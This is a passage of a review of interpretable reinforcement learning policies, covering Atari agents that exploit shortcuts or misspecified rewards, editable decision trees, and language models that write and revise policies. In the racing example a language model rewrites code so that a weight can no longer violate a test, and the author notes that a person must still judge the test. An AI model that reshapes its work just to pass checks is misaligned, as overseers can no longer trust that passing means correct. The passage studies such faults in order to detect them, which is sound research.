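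Size is probably not the only thing that limits how well people understand a policy. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) tested whether people predict an algorithm better when they already know the concept it relies on, the concept forms a single compact idea, and the algorithm applies it as they would. When an algorithm met all three conditions, participants predicted its behaviour with 85% accuracy, compared with 54% otherwise. Meeting only one or two had no significant effect. The algorithms weren't agent policies, but the result would explain why some short policies are confusing. The factory scheduling program, for example, is only six lines long, but its misnamed "machine load balance" could lead a reader to predict the wrong rule.

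The format of a very small rule may hardly affect how well people understand it. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read financial rules in four forms, including a short equation, a points system and a statement of whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. With each form, 92 to 100% of their answers about a feature's effect were correct. People in finance preferred the directional statement in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers preferred a points system in 72%. A designer could therefore give each group the form it prefers with little loss of understanding.

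Format matters more when the reader has to combine several pieces of information. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* compared two summaries of how a team of agents divides its work. The first was a table of who does which task, with a list of rules for the order of tasks. The second was a set of separate graphs, one per agent, which participants had to compare to see how the agents cooperated. The graphs could also mislead participants, because each highlighted the most likely sequence for one agent considered alone, and the sequences for different agents might not fit together.

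For a small policy with familiar features, there is reasonable evidence that a tree helps people predict an agent's behavior better than text does, at least when they have time to read it. The case for programs is weaker and depends on readers having some programming experience. No comparable evidence exists for INTERPRETER's 64-node trees or VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong. A team that plans to rely on a policy of that size should first test it on its own readers by showing them new states, including some that reach rarely used leaves, and asking what the agent will do.

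## Finding and correcting faults by reading the policy

Someone who can follow a policy still has to notice what is wrong with it, preferably before anyone deploys the agent. Reading the policy helps most with faults that don't lower the agent's score in training. In the best-documented example, agents that usually win at Atari Pong depend on the wrong object.

### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the agent's paddle guards the right side of the screen and the opponent's guards the left. The agent wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

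Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. With a correlation that high, predictions of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle are typically off by about 9% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels in which the agent's paddle can move, the typical error is 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that tracked only the opponent's paddle would usually still hit the ball.

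Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with agents they call SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses each action in three stages:

1. List the objects on the screen, with properties such as their type, position, previous position and colour.
2. Calculate relations between them with fixed functions, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
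3. Choose an action from these values with a decision tree, copied from a small network that learned by trial and error.

Each stage is a bottleneck because it receives only what the previous stage passes on, so the policy can't respond to anything that has no name.

For one state of Pong, the researchers read the path through the decision tree and saw that the agent's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led them to look more closely at how the opponent moves. They suggest that the agent used the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen, which makes its position less reliable.

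A good player also watches the opponent, to aim past it, so the path alone wasn't proof of a fault. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and their agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary networks that played from screen images fell in the same way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, hadn't revealed the fault, because they marked both paddles and the ball, as they might for a player aiming past the opponent.

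To correct the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. Returns in Pong run from −21 to 21, and random play earns −20.7:

| Agent | Return in the normal game | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network playing from images | 16.4 | About random |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBot retrained without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

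The standard deviations in the normal game are between 1.5 and 1.9, so nobody could have identified the sound agent from its score. In another version of the game, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues chart those results without giving the exact returns, but the retrained agent can't see the opponent, so a motionless one can't mislead it.

### Editing the program directly

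INTERPRETER's short Python programs allow a quicker correction. One of the six tests in the Pong program that Kohler and colleagues extracted uses the opponent's height:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: move down
    else: move up
```

The only change to the program was to replace `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program did as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still. The edit needed no training, whereas training the corrected SCoBot for Pong took nearly six hours.

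This edit was unusually safe, however, because the two heights are almost always the same in the normal game, so swapping one for the other could hardly affect the normal score. Most faults have no such substitute. If the highway car brakes under a grey sky, no other feature can replace sky colour in that test, and the designer has to work out when the car should brake.

The line is also harder to interpret than it looks. Judging by the program's other tests, a larger value means lower on the screen, so the original test moves the paddle down when the opponent is near the top, which isn't simply following the opponent. A reader can see that the program depends on the wrong object without understanding why the paddle moves this way.

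In Seaquest, the submarine game, the fault was in the reward. According to the instruction manual, the player should rescue as many divers as possible, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for each diver collected, so the agent learned to fight and rarely brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up if `diver_0.x` is greater than 0. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

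That is a very large improvement, but the new line overrides everything below it, so the submarine rises without shooting or dodging whenever the line's condition holds. Kohler and colleagues don't report the game score after the edit, so it isn't clear whether the rescues lowered it. The edit also doesn't change the reward, so a new agent trained with that reward will probably have the same fault.

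Delfosse and colleagues corrected a similar fault by changing the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to free her joey, but agents can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the retrained agents completed the level every time. Retraining takes longer than adding a line, but the whole policy can adapt to the new goal.

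The third INTERPRETER edit was for Tennis, where no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. Players change ends, and the teacher's strategy depends on which side of the net it is on. Kohler and colleagues extracted a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote one test to choose between them. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes. The two halves total 64 nodes, so size can't explain the advantage over the 64-node program. CART probably missed the split because it selects tests one at a time, and testing the side of the court may only help in combination with later tests. The edit relied on knowing the game, and a designer could have thought of it without reading the first program.

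### Ratings from 19 practitioners

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies: the INTERPRETER program, a set of polynomial equations, a long list of rules from a SCoBot, and nine weighted logic rules from a method called NUDGE. The practitioners scored each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how well they could follow the way the policy used them, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER had the highest average on the first three measures, with NUDGE second.

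Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the ratings for a policy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, its average would be uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction. All the participants were specialists whom the researchers had contacted, and they gave their names. They judged one policy per method in one game, and the researchers told them in the instructions that they didn't have to read the policies carefully.

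More importantly, participants didn't have to find or correct any faults. The researchers asked them whether they could check that each policy chose the right action for the right reasons. Participants gave their highest trust ratings to the INTERPRETER program, which still contained a known shortcut, the test on the opponent's height. The other policies also used the opponent's position, so this doesn't make INTERPRETER worse than the others. But asking the 19 participants whether they saw anything wrong would have been much more informative than the ratings.

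### How much reading contributed

The Pong discovery is evidence that people can find faults by reading a policy. Delfosse and colleagues say that the shortcut was previously unknown, and they found it by following a path through the tree. The INTERPRETER edits are weaker evidence, because by then the researchers knew what to look for. Delfosse is also a joint first author of the INTERPRETER paper, which cites the earlier work for the faults in both Pong and Seaquest.

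A designer might also have found these faults without a readable policy. Anyone who watches the Seaquest agent can see that it leaves the divers behind. The Pong shortcut is harder to spot by watching, but the experiment that confirmed it doesn't require a readable policy. Pong has only three moving objects, so a designer could hide each in turn and see whether the score collapses when it shouldn't. With 50 features, there would be 50 such tests, plus 1,225 for pairs of features, and some changes would make the game impossible to play. Reading the policy doesn't seem to me to prove a fault, but it can save work by showing the designer which tests to run first.

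Both groups also used object positions supplied by OCAtari, a tool for Atari games that Kohler and colleagues say reads them from the console's memory. Detecting the objects with a camera would add errors. The list of objects can also omit something important. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to act on the submarine's oxygen level if the gauge isn't among its inputs. A reader would then find no faulty line in its program, because the fault is a missing line.

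Even a correction that looks sensible can cause a new fault. In Skiing, the reward for passing between flags comes only at the end of the run, which makes it hard for an agent to learn what earned it. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The final agent had a return of −6,530, compared with −23,004 for an agent without guidance and −4,336 for a human player.

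Hiding information can also do harm. For each game, the researchers removed the concepts they considered unimportant, which in Boxing lowered the return from 97.1 to 69.0. The return probably fell because they had removed previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the agent could see where the other boxer was but not which way he was moving. A designer who hides a concept or edits a line therefore has to test the whole policy again, including in situations unrelated to the original fault.

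A controlled test would need designers who don't know the fault. Researchers could plant shortcuts in some policies and leave others sound, so that they could count false alarms as well as discoveries. One group would get the readable policy. The other would get a network with the same behaviour, along with recordings, importance maps and a way to change the game. Both groups would have equal time. The researchers would then run each corrected agent in the normal game, a version that exposes the fault, and other versions the designers hadn't seen. If 70% of people found the fault with the readable policy and 30% without it, a study with about 24 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the work on SCoBots or INTERPRETER includes such a test.

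### Letting a language model write the tests

In October 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Meta automated much of this checking. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, apply it to structured policies, the graphs of named quantities from Zhu's thesis. A rollout is a recorded run of the policy. The method works as follows:

1. A large language model reads a description of the task and writes the structure of a policy as code.
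2. Imitation learning fits the weights to one demonstration.
3. The language model reads the structure, lists how the policy ought to behave, and writes a test for each expectation.
4. The program runs the policy and records every observation, intermediate value, weight and action in a table.
5. The tests run on this table. The language model reads the results and then revises the structure, asks for more tests or stops.
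6. After a revision, the process repeats from step 2, by default for up to six rounds.

On a car racing task, one test checked whether the car steered back towards the centre after leaving the track. In a run of 1,000 steps, it was off the track for 74 and steered towards the centre in only 11 of those. The language model responded by multiplying the centring part of the steering by

$$1 + k \max(0, |x| - h),$$

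where $x$ is the car's distance from the centre line, $h$ is half the width of the track, and imitation learning sets the strength $k$. With $h = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, a car at a distance of 0.3 steers back twice as hard as before, while a car on the track behaves as it did.

With imitation learning alone, policies with the revised structure had an average return of 882.0 over ten training runs, compared with 766.5 for the first structure and 871.0 for the human driver. Further reinforcement learning removed most of the advantage over the first structure. After about 2,000 practice runs, the first structure reached 901.1 and the revised structure 906.5, though the revised structure had reached 900.5 after about 400. On a second task, in which a robot opens a door, revision reduced the smallest distance between the handle and its target by about 80%.

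Testing the policy helped more than rereading its code. When Zhu and colleagues asked the language model to improve the structure without any results from the policy's runs, the return collapsed. Giving the model the whole table worked better, but the return dropped to 415.4 after the second revision before it recovered. With test results, the return stayed above 839 throughout. This comparison seems to rest on a single series of revisions for each kind of feedback, so the exact figures may not repeat. The result is still consistent with the Pong example, where reading the policy suggested a fault and an experiment confirmed it.

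A person still has to describe the task and provide the demonstration. For car racing, the description defines each observation, including which direction is positive, and gives the width of the track. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's tests may miss some kinds of failure, because the model writes them from the existing structure and the names of the recorded columns. They have tried the method only on tasks with a small number of readable inputs.

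A person also has to decide what to do when the tests and the demonstration disagree. The first racing policy had a term for wheel slip that should have lowered the car's target speed, but its fitted weight was +0.17, which raised it. The "slip" variable was actually the average wheel speed. The language model redefined the variable twice, but the weight was positive both times. It then rewrote the code so that the weight could not be positive, and the fitted value was −0.004. The weights aren't directly comparable because the variable's scale also changed, but a value so close to zero suggests that the demonstration gave little support for slowing down when the wheels slip. The policy now passes the test, but someone who knows about driving still has to judge whether the test was right.

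Correcting the Pong agent would also take this kind of judgement. In the normal game, an agent that follows the opponent could still pass a test of whether its paddle keeps level with the ball. The language model might detect from the policy's structure that the agent uses the opponent's position, but a person would have to decide whether it should, and think of running the game with an opponent that stands still.

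## Letting people write and change an agent's policy

Researchers who could program made all the corrections to the Atari agents. A taxi driver or a nurse may know their job far better than any programmer but be unable to write code. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets such a person describe a policy in ordinary words. A network translates the description into a decision tree, reinforcement learning improves the tree, and a program generates an explanation of the result for the person. Training has a warm start because it begins from the person's policy, whereas a neural network usually begins from random weights.

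### From an instruction to a tree and back

In one of their two tasks, a taxi serves an airport, a city and a village. The city always has passengers, but traffic may delay the taxi on the way there. The road to the village is clear, but the taxi may have to wait for a passenger. The agent observes the taxi's location, the traffic towards the city and the waiting time in the village. It can drive to one of the three places or wait.

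Suppose a driver writes, "If the road to the city is jammed, try the village, unless there's a long wait there. Otherwise go to the city." (This instruction and the numbers below are invented.) The system then works as follows:

1. An encoder network weights the words in each sentence by importance and combines them into a list of numbers. It then combines the sentences in the same way, to represent the whole description.
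2. A decoder network writes the tree from the root down. It picks each test from a fixed list, opens a branch for each answer, and continues until every branch ends in an action.
3. A program turns the tests into soft ones, so that they have gradients.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the tree to increase its return.
5. The program hardens the tree again and uses a sentence template to describe it.

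After the second step, the driver's policy looks like this:

```
Is there heavy traffic towards the city?
├─ no  → drive to the city
└─ yes → Is the wait in the village over 10 minutes?
         ├─ yes → drive to the city
         └─ no  → drive to the village
```

With a steepness of 0.5, the soft version of the second test gives the "yes" branch a weight of 0.82 for a 13-minute wait, so in heavy traffic the taxi would drive to the city with probability 0.82 and to the village with probability 0.18. If even a 7-minute wait turns out to be worse than sitting in traffic, training lowers the threshold, perhaps to 6 minutes. The final explanation would then include the sentence, "If there is heavy traffic towards the city and the wait in the village is over 6 minutes, drive to the city." The driver can see that the number has changed and object to it.

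That last step matters because training optimizes the reward, and nothing makes the agent keep following the original instruction. If the driver avoids the village for a reason that the reward leaves out, such as a dangerous road, the agent may learn to go there anyway. A test may even switch to a different feature, because training adjusts the weights of all the features and hardening keeps only the largest weight.

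### How often the translation is right

To train the translator, Tambwekar and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to build a tree by dragging tests and actions into a diagram, and then to describe it in their own words. They kept 200 pairs of trees and descriptions for the taxi and 200 for a simulated three-lane highway. Automatic paraphrasing increased each set to almost 1,000 pairs. The descriptions averaged 81 words for the taxi and 92 for the highway.

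The table gives the share of descriptions that each translator turned into exactly the right tree:

| Translator | Taxi | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the tree as one flat sequence | 75.5% | 59.7% |
| Writes the tree branch by branch | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a pretrained language model | 83.9% | 75.3% |
| Full system, which also weights words and sentences | 87.0% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from writing the tree branch by branch. The full system outperforms the simpler version by about one percentage point or less, which is smaller than the standard deviations.

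On the highway, about one description in five produced the wrong tree. Some wrong trees are still sensible. In one example, the translator replaced "drive to the city" with a test of the waiting time followed by the drive. A person would have to read the tree before training to notice that it wasn't the policy they had described.

These accuracies may be too high for two reasons. If paraphrases of the same description ended up in both the training and the test data, the translator was tested on text very close to what it was trained on. Participants also wrote their descriptions with a finished tree in front of them, so the text probably follows the tree's structure. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse on instructions that people write without building a tree first.

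They also acknowledge assuming, without testing it, that people would rather write a description than build a tree. Every participant had built a tree of up to four levels, so the diagram alone might be enough for tasks this small. Four years later, Zhu's structured policies used a large language model for the translation, which needs no dataset of this kind.

### Whether the warm start raises the return

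Tambwekar and colleagues compared a tree initialized from a description with a randomly initialized soft tree and a neural network. In both tasks, the first tree started with a higher return and reached a higher maximum than the second, which did better than the network. They plot these returns but don't give the numbers.

The comparison favours the descriptions because it includes only the best of 15 to 25 trees that people specified. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so selection alone could produce a sizeable lead. The result shows that some people's descriptions make good starting points, but a designer who asks one driver for one description can't count on the same benefit.

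The plotted returns also come from the soft trees during training, not from the hardened tree that the person reads. Tambwekar and colleagues cite Silva and colleagues as evidence that hardening needn't reduce performance, but Marton and colleagues later found that it could severely reduce the return. If it did so here, the tree that people read would drive much worse than the soft tree that produced the plotted returns.

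In their driving study of explanation formats, which used policies from the same collection, people predicted the car's behavior better with trees than with text. But each participant read a policy that somebody else had written, so the study doesn't test whether people notice when training has changed a policy they wrote themselves.

### Editing a teammate between rounds

People can also change a policy after working with the agent. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint score by delivering as many soups as they can. The researchers made the players move simultaneously, so that an agent couldn't raise the score just by acting faster than a person.

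The experiment had two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, who have to pass items across it. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points, compared with 30 for a soup with one ingredient.

The tree agent observes 13 yes-or-no features, which describe the pots, the counters and what each cook is holding. Its actions are whole tasks, such as getting an onion. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves, because larger trees learned better, and then removed every test whose answer already followed from the tests above it, such as a second check for whether the agent is holding an onion. This pruning left the agent's behaviour unchanged and reduced the trees to two leaves in the first kitchen and three in the second.

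The neural teammate used fictitious co-play, a method that trains a network with many simulated partners of different skill. Here there were 96 of them. Before any participants played, the researchers tested both kinds of agent over 50 games with simulated teammates:

| Kitchen | Tree agent | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

For Optional Collaboration, they also wrote two simple strategies by hand. The strategy where the cooks work individually scored 306, and the one where they collaborate scored 408. So even the network scored slightly lower than the individual strategy.

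Fifty people aged 18 to 32 took part, ten in each of five groups. Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and aimed for the highest score in the last one. Between rounds, the groups did different things:

- The first group edited the tree. They could add or remove tests, change the features and actions, and adjust the probability of each action, in a tree of up to 16 leaves and with no time limit.
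- The second group waited while the agent retrained for five minutes, using a model of the person's play. They then saw the new tree.
- The third group saw the tree, which stayed the same throughout.
- The fourth group played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- The fifth group played with the network, which also stayed the same.

### What editing achieved

Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score. In Forced Coordination, the network group did significantly better than all four tree groups. In Optional Collaboration, it did significantly better than every group except the one that edited the tree. The editors did significantly better there than the people who only saw the tree (p < 0.05), as they did in the last round alone. No group came close to the 408 points that the hand-written collaborative strategy scored.

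People who could see the tree did not score measurably higher than people who played with the same tree hidden. But with ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trees were also tiny. A person can probably learn a policy with one or two tests by playing with the agent for a few minutes, so a diagram would add little.

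In Optional Collaboration, scores rose significantly from the first round to the fourth both for the people who edited the tree and for those whose agent retrained (p < 0.01 for each). With ten people, the researchers' test gives p < 0.01 only if about eight or more improve, so a few exceptional players can't explain the gains. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The editors' scores there fell after the first round and then rose, and in the last two rounds several editors beat the network group's best score.

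The network was already the better player, by 88 points in the first kitchen and 124 in the second, so its lead doesn't show that people work better with agents they can't read. To test the effect of readability, the researchers would have needed a network that scored about the same as the tree. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better ways to train readable teammates.

The comparison among the tree groups is fairer because they all started with the same policy. But it's unclear whether the editors would have as much success with other agents. Their tree for Optional Collaboration initially scored 171, far below the 306 that a simple strategy could earn, so it probably had obvious flaws. An untrained person might make an already competent agent worse. The editors also had unlimited time to think about the game, while the groups with no tree to look at were only shown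 a page that gave them a short pause.

Not everyone found editing easy, and participants gave the interface an average usability score of 58 (standard deviation 28). In Optional Collaboration, people who knew decision trees well improved more than others (p < 0.01). Most of the participants studied engineering, so drivers or nurses might gain less from the same interface. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people might find language easier to use than a tree diagram, and Tambwekar and colleagues took the language approach.

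People seemed to like being able to edit their teammate. In Optional Collaboration, those who could rated the teamwork as more fluent than people with the hidden tree or the retrained one did. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from the network group's, even though the network was a better player to begin with.

### Having a language model write the teammate

Editing would be less of a burden if the tree were already a good teammate. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, have a large language model, GPT-4o, write the tree in the first place. Their method is called Co-π-tree, and it works as follows:

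1. The model writes one tree that predicts what the partner is doing, based mainly on what the partner is holding and did last. It then writes a second tree that chooses the agent's action and can use this prediction.
2. The model translates both trees into a Python function.
3. The function plays with a practice partner. A program records each scene, the agent's action, and whether the prediction was right.
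4. If the score is at least as high as the best so far, the program keeps the new trees. Otherwise it goes back to the previous ones.
5. The model reads the record, identifies a branch that lowered the score, and suggests a change to it.

This repeats for ten rounds, after which the agent runs on the Python function alone. If the first tree predicts, for example, that the partner will deliver the finished soup, the second can send the agent to fetch onions for the next soup.

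Zhang and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens with partners it had not practised with. These are averages of their results over all five kitchens and both player positions:

| Agent | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Co-π-tree | 153.6 |
| Co-π-tree, with an action tree that ignores the prediction | 155.0 |
| Co-π-tree without a prediction tree | 145.1 |
| Co-π-tree without the repair rounds | 142.1 |
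| CausalPlan | 144.4 |
| ProAgent | 142.3 |
| Fictitious co-play network | 108.6 |

ProAgent and CausalPlan call a language model repeatedly during the game. Co-π-tree needed 77.7% fewer calls than their average and took 97.1% less time to choose an action. The paper's headline result is that Co-π-tree earned a 35.4% higher reward than the average of eight other agents, but several of those were weak. It earned about 6% more than the strongest of them, CausalPlan.

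Fictitious co-play also produced the network that did so well compared with the trees in the 2024 study. Here, fictitious co-play did much worse than a tree, so trees aren't necessarily poor teammates. But Co-π-tree only has to choose among a few tasks, such as "pick up an onion", and a hand-written program works out the movements. The other agents used their own interfaces, so part of Co-π-tree's lead may come from that program.

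Co-π-tree had its weakest results in Forced Coordination, where it earned 35.6 as the second player, compared with 61.3 for the best network. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tree can adapt too closely to its practice partner's habits, such as when that partner leaves an onion on the counter. A new partner with different habits may not be in the right place to use what the agent passes to it.

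They also had 20 volunteers play with the full method and the two versions that drop or ignore the prediction. The full method had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, and most of its leads were statistically significant. With artificial partners, the version that ignored the prediction had been slightly better. The researchers suggest that artificial partners may be harder to predict. The volunteers only played the game and did not read or edit the trees, so the study did not test whether being able to read a teammate's tree helps people.

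### Reading one of the repairs

Zhang and colleagues print one set of trees for a small kitchen called Cramped Room, before and after repair. The average score was 160.0 before repair and 186.7 after. In the original tree, an agent with empty hands fetched a dish whenever a soup was ready. The first repair made it fetch an onion instead if any pot still had room.

That repair probably had no effect. Cramped Room has only one pot, and a pot that holds a finished soup is full, so a soup can't be ready while a pot still has room. The new condition should therefore never apply. The higher score presumably came from other changes to the tree or from chance. The language model's explanation, that the change would reduce idle time, sounds convincing unless the reader knows there is only one pot.

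The printed tree also doesn't make clear whether earlier or later rules take precedence. The first four action rules cover every object the agent can hold, as well as empty hands. If the program stops at the first rule that applies, it never reaches the later rules, which are the only ones that use the prediction about the partner. If later rules override earlier ones, the prediction does affect the action. Anyone who wanted to edit this tree would first have to check the Python code to see which rules the agent follows.

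A person could edit that code or ask the language model to change a branch, but the researchers didn't try either. Such edits would be a natural way to deal with the problem in Forced Coordination. For example, a cook who always leaves onions on the same counter could say so, and the model could add a branch for it.

### Reward trees

People can also influence a policy without editing it. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) examines whether people prefer AI teammates they can control, and changes training so that a person can steer the learned policy directly. Tom Bewley and several colleagues developed reward trees, which let people shape and read the agent's goal instead of its policy. A reward tree has the same form as a decision tree policy, but each leaf contains a reward instead of an action.

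The tree comes from people's preferences. They compare recordings of an agent and choose the one they prefer, which is easier than writing down numerical rewards. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which applies the method to flying, divides the learning into four stages:

1. Estimate a total score for each recording from the comparisons.
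2. Give each leaf a reward, based on these scores.
3. Grow the tree by adding tests.
4. Prune tests that the tree doesn't need.

The first stage uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the recording with the higher score. If recordings $A$ and $B$ have scores $g_A$ and $g_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_A - g_B)}}.$$

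With scores of 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. The algorithm looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

For the highway car, a small reward tree might look like this:

```
Is the gap ahead under 10 m?
├─ yes → −5 per second
└─ no  → Is own speed above 25 m/s?
         ├─ yes → +1 per second
         └─ no  → 0
```

Suppose on drive A the car spends 2 seconds too close to another car and 30 seconds driving fast with enough room. Its total is $2 \times (-5) + 30 = 20$. On drive B, it is never too close and drives fast for 15 seconds, for a total of 15. The tree ranks drive A higher. If people prefer drive B, the penalty for a short gap is too small. With the other rewards unchanged, the penalty must be more than 7.5 per second for drive B to rank higher.

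A reward tree like this could help explain why the highway car keeps going at 15 m/s with a gap of only 5 m. A designer can see that the reward penalises such a gap, and would next check whether the training included enough slow traffic. But the tree can't show that the car has this fault. It describes only the goal, and an agent trained on it may still have a neural policy, so the designer has to test the agent to find out how it pursues that goal.

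*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) reports that the method learned compact reward trees that matched the intended goals in four environments. It also reports that learning from a fixed set of recordings sometimes led to causal confusion, in which the reward depends on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. For example, if the drives that people preferred all took place under a blue sky, the tree might reward a blue sky. When people instead gave feedback while the agent was still learning, the reward could become fixed too early. A person can find a test for sky colour by reading the tree, but a reward that was fixed too early may look sensible because the behaviour that would expose its fault hasn't occurred yet.
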